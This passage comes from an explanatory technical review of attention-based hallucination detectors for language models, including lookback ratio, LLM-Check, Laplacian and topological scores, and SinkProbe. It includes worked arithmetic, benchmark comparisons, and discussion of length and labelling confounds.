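When the model writes the next token, the head uses token 3's row. The two averages are (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so the ratio is 0.6. Because these are averages per token, the ratio is only 0.47 if 100 supplied tokens share 90% of the attention and 10 new tokens share the rest. At the first word of an answer there are no new tokens, so the formula divides by zero. *LEMON* (2026), which aims to build detectors that work on models they weren't trained on, sets the new tokens' average to 0 in this case, which makes the ratio 1.

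Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's lookback ratio over a stretch of the answer and trained a linear probe on the averages from all heads. For LLaMA-2 7B, a probe trained on answers to questions had an AUROC of 0.912 on other answers and 0.853 on summaries. A probe on the model's hidden states did about as well, at 0.914 and 0.836. Those tests used the known start and end of each false passage. When the researchers instead split the text into eight-token chunks, the AUROC on summaries fell to 0.661 for the lookback ratio and 0.577 for the hidden states.

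The probe can also guide the model's writing. The model sampled eight continuations at a time, and the method kept the one the probe rated most faithful. On one set of news articles, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. This isn't a causal test of attention, because the method chooses between finished pieces of text without changing any attention weights.

The method of Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, needs no training. Its attention score measures how much tokens attend to themselves. For one head and a text of $T$ tokens, numbered from 0, it is

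$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \ln A_{ii}$$

where $A_{ii}$ is the attention token $i$ gives itself. The example gives (ln 1 + ln 0.3 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1)/4 = −1.28. If the model that wrote an answer is closed, a different model can read the answer and supply the attention maps. In that case the maps can't reveal how the error arose, because they come from a model that didn't make it.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treated the map as a network through which information flows, and suspected that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in it. Mathematicians study the structure of a network with a table called its *Laplacian*, here $L = D - A$. $A$ is the attention map, and the diagonal of $D$ holds the average attention that each token receives from itself and later tokens:

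$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1} A_{ui}$$

When tokens are numbered from 0, exactly $T - i$ tokens can attend to token $i$, so the divisor is never zero. The method uses the Laplacian's eigenvalues, which summarise its structure. Every entry above the Laplacian's diagonal is zero, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, $\lambda_i = s_i - A_{ii}$. This avoids the heavy computation that finding eigenvalues usually requires.

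| Token | Average attention received, $s_i$ | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5)/4 = 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 1 | (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.20 | 0.3 | −0.10 |
| 2 | (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1/1 = 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average $s_i$ is also known as the token's *sink score*. Token 0 is the attention sink in this map.

The Laplacian detector trains a linear probe on up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from every head. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.889, compared with 0.842 for a probe trained on LLM-Check's scores for each head and 0.532 for the untrained LLM-Check score. These results don't confirm the bottleneck idea. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, object that the eigenvalues also reflect other properties of a network, and that the 2025 paper didn't show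 how they differ between true and false answers.

The fourth method, by Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, measures how loosely the answer is attached to the prompt:

1. Turn each attention weight $w$ into a distance, $1 - w$, so that strong attention means a short distance.
2. Set all distances between prompt tokens to zero.
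3. Find the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens.
4. Add up the lengths of the links and divide by the number of answer tokens.

In the example, tokens 2 and 3 both attend most to token 0. Their distances from it are 0.4 and 0.5, so the total is 0.9 and the score is 0.45.

Bazarova and colleagues averaged this score over at most ten heads, which they chose using a small set of labelled answers. The AUROC for Mistral 7B ranged from 0.60 on news summaries to 0.96 on reading comprehension. In the same tests across five models, LLM-Check scored between 0.44 and 0.61. ReDeEP, which combines attention with the influence of feed-forward layers, scored between 0.37 and 0.73.

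Some of the heads that best separated supported from unsupported answers were also among the model's strongest copying heads. In unsupported answers, these heads often attended strongly to the first token, which fits what Wu and colleagues saw in retrieval heads when a model made up an answer. But this attention doesn't explain why unsupported answers score higher, because strong attention to any prompt token shortens a link. The score rises only if the answer tokens' links to the first token are weaker than the links between supported answers and the words they copy.

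### Why attention sinks form

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is a useful match. The first token is a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to it. If the first token's value vector is small, even a large attention weight on it adds little to the output, so the head has almost no effect.

Research on sinks supports parts of this explanation, according to a review in Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerge during pretraining in many kinds of models and tend to have small value vectors. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent *over-mixing*. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and dozens of layers of blending could make the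 hidden states too similar to tell apart. A sink lets a head avoid blending. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect sinks with unusually large activations in the middle layers, where the model also seems to compress its information.

So an attention sink is a normal part of a working model. A copying head that attends to a sink before an unsupported answer may be doing what it learned to do when there is nothing to copy.

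### Why attention spreads out in long texts

Softmax also limits how sharply a head can focus on one token as the text gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), by Petar Veličković and colleagues, proves that if the matching scores stay within a fixed range, every attention weight eventually shrinks towards zero as more tokens are added.

The reason is that the other tokens' shares add up. Let $g$ be the largest possible gap between two matching scores. A head focuses most sharply when one token has the highest possible score and the other $n - 1$ all have the lowest. The top token's weight is then

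$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}$$

If one token's score before the softmax is 5 higher than every other token's, it receives 91% of the attention among 16 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. Veličković and colleagues trained an attention head on sets of at most 16 items and found that its attention spread more evenly across larger sets.

The theorem applies to heads that attend to the whole text in models with a finite vocabulary, but it doesn't establish how long the text must be for the effect to matter. If one token's attention score is 20 higher than the others, it could still get 99.8% of the attention among a million tokens. Attention can also spread out when there is a sink. For example, the first token may keep 70% of the attention while the other 30% is spread thinly over a thousand words.

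### SinkProbe

SinkProbe, a 2026 detector by Binkowski and colleagues, uses the sink score directly. It trains a linear probe on the highest sink scores from each head, regardless of which tokens they belong to. The researchers tested it on four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using seven sets of factual and mathematical questions. They also trained the same kind of probe on the earlier methods' features.

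SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 0.757 to 0.896. These are the results for the largest model, Mistral Nemo 12B:

| Questions | Self-attention | Laplacian | Lookback ratio | Topological divergence | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.797 | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| UMWP (maths) | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.876 |
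| HaluEvalQA | 0.797 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.749 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.798 | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.821 |

Most of the wins are by about 1%, which is often less than the variation between test runs. The researchers also tried nine values for the number of sink scores to keep per head, and reported SinkProbe's best result on each dataset. They did the same for the Laplacian method, but the lookback ratio has no such setting, so some of SinkProbe's lead over it could come from this tuning. The results are good evidence that sink scores work about as well as more complicated features, but weaker evidence that they work better.

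The paper argues that the earlier methods work because they partly measure attention to sinks. How strong the connection is depends on the method:

- **Laplacian eigenvalues.** The connection is exact, because each eigenvalue is a sink score minus the token's attention to itself.
- **LLM-Check's self-attention score.** The more attention a token gives to sinks, the less it has left for itself. The connection is indirect, because attention to any other token has the same effect.
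- **The lookback ratio.** A sink in the answer lowers the ratio, while one in the supplied text raises it. The researchers acknowledge that there is no algebraic link between the ratio and sink scores. (Their paper also puts attention to the answer on top of the fraction, so a high ratio there means the opposite of what it does in the original.)
- **Topological divergence.** A strong sink provides short links, so it is likely to be part of the shortest set.

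A detector that keeps only the largest eigenvalues will often leave out the main sink, even though eigenvalues and sink scores are exactly related. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is its sink score minus 1 and can't be above zero. In the worked example, the strongest sink has the lowest eigenvalue.

A better sign that the detectors have something in common is that the lookback ratio predicts wrong answers to trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.866 for Mistral Nemo. Those prompts contained no article for the answer to be faithful to, so the ratio must be picking up more than faithfulness to a source. (Whether these detectors respond to falsehood at all, or to features such as answer length, is a separate question.)

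The highest sink score in a head nearly always belonged to a token in the prompt, usually the marker that begins the text. Lower-ranked sinks were more often in the answer, especially in maths solutions. Most were punctuation, spaces or formatting. SinkProbe improved noticeably when it used two to five scores per head instead of one, so these weaker sinks also seem to matter. A version of the probe that penalised unnecessary features kept only 1% to 4% of the scores, mainly from the middle and final layers.

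Binkowski and colleagues also conclude that the probe relies most on sinks with large value vectors, which can change a head's output considerably. Their evidence is that, among the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the sink scores mattered most to the probe in those where attention outputs were unusually large for hallucinated answers. The pattern didn't hold in every layer, and the comparison doesn't isolate the value vectors, because the length of an attention output also depends on the attention weights.

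The researchers say that sink scores correlate with hallucinations but don't show that sinks cause them. They suggest testing for causation by changing how sinks form, for example by ablating heads. A plausible alternative is that missing knowledge raises the sink score. Ferrando and colleagues made heads attend less to a name by steering its hidden state towards "unknown". The attention removed from the name has to go to other tokens, and some of it may go to a sink. If so, preventing the sink from forming wouldn't supply the missing fact.

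### Studies that report opposite effects

If attention patterns reveal hallucination, one might expect studies to agree on what the pattern looks like. They don't.

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention is from being evenly spread. If a head attends to $T$ tokens, its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from an even spread is

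$$\ln T - H$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the attention weights, which has the same formula as semantic entropy. Diffuse attention has high entropy, so a high divergence means concentrated attention. Van Dijk tested three models on trivia, multi-step questions, maths and TruthfulQA, and a probe trained on these divergences had AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.95. Wrong answers were more likely to contain moments of extremely concentrated attention. In the trivia answers, names made up about 73% of the most extreme 1% of words, but they also made up 67% of all words in that analysis (961 of 1,445), so they were only slightly overrepresented.

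In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) gave maths problems to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and measured the entropy of attention and how much it varied between layers. These attention features predicted errors slightly to moderately better than output probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.70 compared with 0.58 to 0.69. High peaks in entropy, where attention was very diffuse, predicted wrong answers.

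Jalilifard and colleagues found different patterns in different models:

| Source | Models | Questions | Pattern in wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dijk | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B | Factual and maths | More moments of extreme concentration |
| More and Pawar | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B | Maths | Higher peak entropy, but lower average entropy |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Factual | More diffuse attention, lower self-attention in most heads |
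| Jalilifard and colleagues | Phi-4, Qwen3 32B | Factual | Little or no change in spread, higher self-attention in most heads |
| Bazarova and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B | Tasks with supplied text | More attention to the first token in selected heads |

The findings disagree partly because concentration and self-attention, meaning how much a token attends to itself, are separate properties. Suppose a head at the third token gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 5% each to the second and third. If it instead gives 90% to the third token and 5% to each of the others, its attention is just as concentrated, with the same entropy of 0.39, but the token's attention to itself has risen from 5% to 90%. A study that finds more concentration is therefore compatible with one that finds lower self-attention.

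Van Dijk's result also concerns extremes, while Jalilifard and colleagues compared averages. If a model's attention is usually broad but occasionally focuses almost entirely on one token, it will be diffuse on average and still have more moments of extreme concentration. This could reconcile their results for Llama and Mistral, although neither paper tests it.

More and Pawar's result combines both kinds of measure. Their classifier treated high peak entropy as a warning sign but high average entropy as a good one. This might mean attention suddenly scatters when the reasoning fails. However, the peak and the average probably rise and fall together, and a linear classifier can give two closely related features weights with opposite signs without either sign meaning much by itself. The larger model was also tested on only 254 problems.

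Jalilifard and colleagues used the same questions, measures and kind of judge for every model, yet self-attention was higher in the wrong answers of Phi-4 and Qwen3 32B and mostly lower in those of Llama and Mistral. Differing definitions can't explain this result, so it is the best evidence that whether self-attention is higher or lower in wrong answers depends on the model. It isn't clear which property of the models matters, because Phi-4 and Qwen3 32B are larger than the other two and also differ from them in design. The researchers also caution that their measures can't separate a failure to share information from the normal effects of attention sinks.

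The effect of the task is harder to isolate. More and Pawar tested only maths on small models, and Jalilifard and colleagues tested only factual questions on larger ones, so a difference between their results could come from either the task or the model.

Some of the confusion comes from conflicting accounts of earlier results. According to its method diagram, LLM-Check flags an answer when its score is at or above a threshold, so high self-attention is the warning sign. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) describes it the same way. But the SinkProbe paper says that Sriramanan and colleagues observed lower scores in hallucinated answers, and *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) also treats weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. Both directions occur in Jalilifard and colleagues' data,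 so anyone using this score has to check which one applies to their model.

A trained probe learns a separate weight for each feature, so it can use strong attention to a sink as evidence of hallucination in one head and of a correct answer in another. A high AUROC therefore shows that attention patterns differ between right and wrong answers, but not that hallucination has one characteristic pattern.

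Van Dijk also looked at which heads the probes used and found none that appeared for all three model families, and none that appeared for all four datasets. The signal seems to be spread over many heads, since removing the 50 most important heads from a probe for Llama 3.2 3B raised its AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872. The lack of overlap between families is less informative than it sounds, because Van Dijk counted a head as shared only if it had the same layer and head number, and the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models could have heads that do the same job in different positions.

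Chuang and colleagues got around the numbering problem by fitting a regression that estimated the 1,024 lookback ratios of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model from the 1,600 of the 13-billion-parameter one. A detector trained on the smaller model then had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81 on the larger one, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for detectors trained on the larger model. Some of the signal evidently carries over between two models of the same family. Renumbering the heads might not be enough to transfer a detector between families whose self-attention changes in opposite directions.

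## Whether attention detectors measure falsehood or something else

A detector can achieve a high AUROC by picking up on some difference between right and wrong answers other than falsehood itself. Dubanowska and colleagues found that flagging every data-to-text response, regardless of its content, worked about as well as a published detector. Attention detectors could be using similar shortcuts.

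### Answer length

Suppose a model writes 20 answers, and the long ones are more often wrong:

| Length | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 8 | 2 |
| 12 words | 2 | 8 |

Suppose eight of ten wrong answers are long and eight of ten right answers are short. A detector scores every short answer 0.2 and every long one 0.6, with higher scores more suspect. Of the 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer scores higher in 64 and ties in 32. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80. This would be a respectable result for a published detector, but among answers of the same length the AUROC is 0.5, because their scores are all tied.

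Attention scores can depend on a text's length for purely arithmetical reasons. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, LLM-Check's self-attention score would be −1.51 for any 10-token text and −3.64 for any 100-token text.

Real hallucinations tend to be longer than faithful answers. In the 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions examined in *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of vision-language models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models and 0.898 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

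Longer answers are more likely to contain an error partly because they make more claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with two claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has about a 64% chance. Length then helps predict whether an answer contains an error, but not which claim is false.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared length with more elaborate detectors on three sets of factual questions. These are the average AUROCs when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers:

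| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore (how much hidden states vary between sampled answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

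Average length beat EigenScore for Mistral but not for Llama, and semantic entropy beat every length measure for both models. EigenScore was also strongly correlated with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), so much of its success may come from length. The measure of variation in length is less of a challenge to these detectors than it seems, because it partly captures disagreement, as semantic entropy does. A model that gives several different answers to a question will usually give answers of different lengths.

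None of these detectors uses attention maps, so the results give a reason to test attention detectors against length but don't show that they would fail.

### Labels that depend on wording

Length can also affect the labels that researchers use to decide which answers are wrong. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. It combines the shared fraction of the answer, $P$, with the shared fraction of the reference, $R$:

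$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The usual rule labels an answer a hallucination if $F$ is below 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra" has nine words, so $P$ is 1/9, $R$ is 1 and $F$ is 0.2. The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination, and would do the same to any correct answer to this question with six or more words. A detector that responds to answer length will therefore appear to detect falsehood.

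*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the choice of labels matters by replacing ROUGE-L labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgements. For Mistral's answers to Google search questions, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for perplexity, from 0.873 to 0.669 for EigenScore and from 0.836 to 0.729 for semantic entropy. (The paper reports the perplexity drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.) The effect was smaller for Llama, and semantic entropy's AUROC on trivia rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

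Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no new claims, raised an AUROC based on ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964. The AI judge also agreed with human annotators much more than ROUGE did, with agreement scores of 0.72 and 0.14. This probably exaggerates the usual gap, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

An AI judge still needs a rule for refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counted them as hallucinations. A refusal is usually a full sentence, while the right answer to a trivia question may be one word, so refusals could partly explain why answer length works as a hallucination detector. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) instead counted "I don't know" as not hallucinated. A detector that only recognised refusals would look useful under the first rule and worse than chance under the second.

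### Tests that control for length

The best way to rule out length as the explanation for a detector's performance is to compare right and wrong answers that are equally long. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) built such test sets for four models, and length alone then separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53. Any detector that does clearly better on such a set must be using something other than length.

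Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, controlled for length more loosely, by sorting answers into four length bands. They studied tool calls, the structured commands a model writes to operate other software. If a user asks for a flight to Sydney and the model fills in a date the user never gave, the date is a contextual hallucination. Their detector is a small trained add-on that runs alongside the model, modifies its own version of the hidden states and identifies the unsupported value.

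For Qwen3-4B, the detector's AUROC was 0.966, 0.965, 0.980 and 0.955 from the shortest band to the longest. Length can still vary within a band, especially the longest, which runs from 174 to 854 characters, but scores this high in every band would be hard to get from length alone. The researchers also tested simply looking for each value in the conversation, which reached an AUROC of only 0.670.

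This shows that a detector can work without relying on length, but it's weaker evidence that the original model's hidden states reveal the error. The add-on processes the whole conversation, so it may partly check the tool call against the user's words, as a separate judge would. A linear probe on the unmodified hidden states reached 0.782, but only 0.616 on unfamiliar tools. The study didn't test attention maps or false statements about the world.

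Other results show that a detector's scores need not depend on length even when hallucination is linked to length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, but the uncertainty scores did not consistently depend on length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured how a model's confidence at the first token of its answer correlates with length. On PopQA, the correlation was −0.13 to −0.16 but nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for correctness. On TriviaQA, a correlation of up to −0.18 remained.

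A detector that runs before the model answers can't measure the answer's length. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) found that when answers were short and constrained, such a detector, which reads hidden states, performed nearly as well as methods that use the answer. It fell behind them on questions with long prompts that required several steps. Length could still slightly affect this detector's results, because a question often indicates how long its answer will be.

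### Falsehoods that rest on a strong pattern

Controlling for length doesn't help if the model processes a falsehood exactly as it processes a fact. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created this situation by training small models on biographies of invented people. A person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random.

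They then asked for the birthplaces of people in the training data and of new people, whom they created by changing a middle name. Any answer about a new person counted as a hallucination. They tested LLM-Check's attention score, perplexity, two measures of entropy and linear probes on hidden states. Some of these worked well when ρ was 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose to 0.9. The same happened when they trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the biographies.

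Suppose 100 people have surnames ending in "-kov", and 90 of them were born in Russia. A model that has learned this pattern but nothing about the individuals answers "Russia" every time, with 90% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but because it is the same for every answer, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5. Its attention heads should also behave the same way for right and wrong answers, since they take the same information from the same kind of surname each time. A detector could do better only if the network also represented the fact that it had not learned about the individual.

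Wang, Dong and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts a label from similar training examples. In one region of their example, the label is +1 for 99% of cases and −1 for the rest, so the average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. With enough data, the prediction in that region approaches 0.98 for both new and training cases. Flagging predictions below a fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.9, therefore misses the exceptions. A method that only memorises would output 0 for every new case, which would make new cases easy to flag, but it would have learned nothing general. The theorem extends to extremely wide neural networks under idealised conditions, but it covers output confidence, not attention.

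The biography experiment tests whether detectors can distinguish known people from unknown ones, which is not quite the same as distinguishing truth from falsehood. If a new person were real and came from the same population, a guess based on the surname would usually be right when ρ is 0.9, so high confidence would be reasonable even though the model is guessing.

The researchers found a similar pattern in larger models answering SimpleQA questions. They approximated ρ by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer, divided by the number that mention at least one of them. They then sorted the questions into five groups by this measure. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector, including the attention score, got worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap.

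The model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one, so the model may have relied on the association with her profession. This evidence is correlational, and the five groups of questions may have differed in other ways, such as topic.

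Confident errors also occur in tool calls. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.639, because the model often invented the same missing value in every sample.

### What attention adds to other signals

Even if attention detectors measure something related to falsehood, other signals might already capture it. Alansari and colleagues tested this on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained the same small neural network on three groups of features: how hidden states changed between layers, how attention changed between layers, and the model's token probabilities.

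They used TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. The table averages their AUROCs over the six models and over both directions of transfer:

| Features | Same dataset | New dataset, same language | Same questions, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.620 | 0.585 | 0.611 |
| Hidden states | 0.684 | 0.647 | 0.556 |
| Probabilities | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.578 |
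| Hidden states and probabilities | 0.708 | 0.676 | 0.582 |
| Attention and probabilities | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.637 |
| All three | 0.715 | 0.687 | 0.605 |

Within a language, hidden states were the best single source, and adding attention to hidden states and probabilities raised the AUROC by only about 0.01. When the detector was applied to a new language, adding attention raised the AUROC by about 0.02, and attention alone did better than hidden states.

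Most of attention's lead over hidden states across languages comes from one model, the Arabic-focused SILMA-9B. The hidden-state detector for SILMA tended to rank answers backwards in the new language, with AUROCs of 0.32 and 0.43. Without SILMA, the average AUROCs are almost equal, at 0.60 for attention and 0.59 for hidden states. Adding attention to the other two groups still raises AUROC by about 0.02.

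The HalluScore results are also less certain than the others because the models got so few of its questions right. Judging by its scores, Phi-4-mini gave only about nine right answers in a test set of 206, so a few answers could change its AUROC considerably. The study measured how attention changes between layers, so sink scores or lookback ratios might add more or less than these features did.

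### Whether attention explains an error

A model may attend mostly to its own writing just before it makes an unsupported claim, but that attention may not have caused the claim. Researchers debated this kind of inference before the current detectors existed, and Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights needn't explain a model's output, because they had found very different weights that produced the same predictions.

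Different attention patterns can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). A head outputs (1, 1) whether it splits its attention equally between the first two tokens or gives it all to the third, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases.

In the same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused severe failures.

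As Kadem and Zheng describe it, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by distinguishing *plausible* explanations, which make sense to people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately describe what the model does. Plausible attention weights may or may not be faithful, and researchers have to intervene to find out. Jain and Wallace's result doesn't settle the matter, because a model can use the weights it has even if other weights would also work. In the example, the first head did get its output from the first two tokens.

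A plausible explanation for why the lookback ratio works is that a model invents things when it stops attending to the supplied text. If this explanation is faithful, moving a head's attention back to that text while keeping the value vectors fixed should make unsupported claims less common. Doing the same to heads the detector ignores should have less effect. A high AUROC can't replace this test. Removing a head's features from a probe, as van Dijk did, can't replace it either, because that changes the detector but not the model.

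Yang and colleagues found that lowering certain heads' attention to text reduced false objects in image descriptions, but raising attention to the image didn't help.

Preventing hallucinations by changing attention requires a faithful explanation, but people can use a detector without one if they only want to know which answers to check.

### Which models researchers have tested

Most tests of attention detectors use open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Jalilifard and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who studied attention to names and other constraints in 2023, tested models with up to 70 billion. The Qwen3 model in the study of learned associations has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

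Outside researchers mostly can't test closed frontier models this way because the companies' interfaces return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights or hidden states. So Wang, Dong and colleagues could study GPT-5 only through its stated confidence and the agreement among ten answers. On average, both were higher when the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The averages include right answers as well as wrong ones, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified.

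Public weights don't remove every obstacle. The same researchers used DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, through an interface with the same limits. Attention maps also become very large. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a model with 1,024 heads computes about 51 billion attention weights, or roughly 100 gigabytes at two bytes each. A detector can summarise each map and then discard it, but the usual fast attention software never writes out the full maps, so researchers have to run a slower version.

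The companies could run these tests on their own models, as Anthropic did when it traced refusals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can at least check for the length confound, which requires only the model's text. *HalluCXR*'s result for Gemini 3 Flash shows that the confound can be strong in a closed model, but testing whether attention adds anything beyond length would require access to the model's internals.
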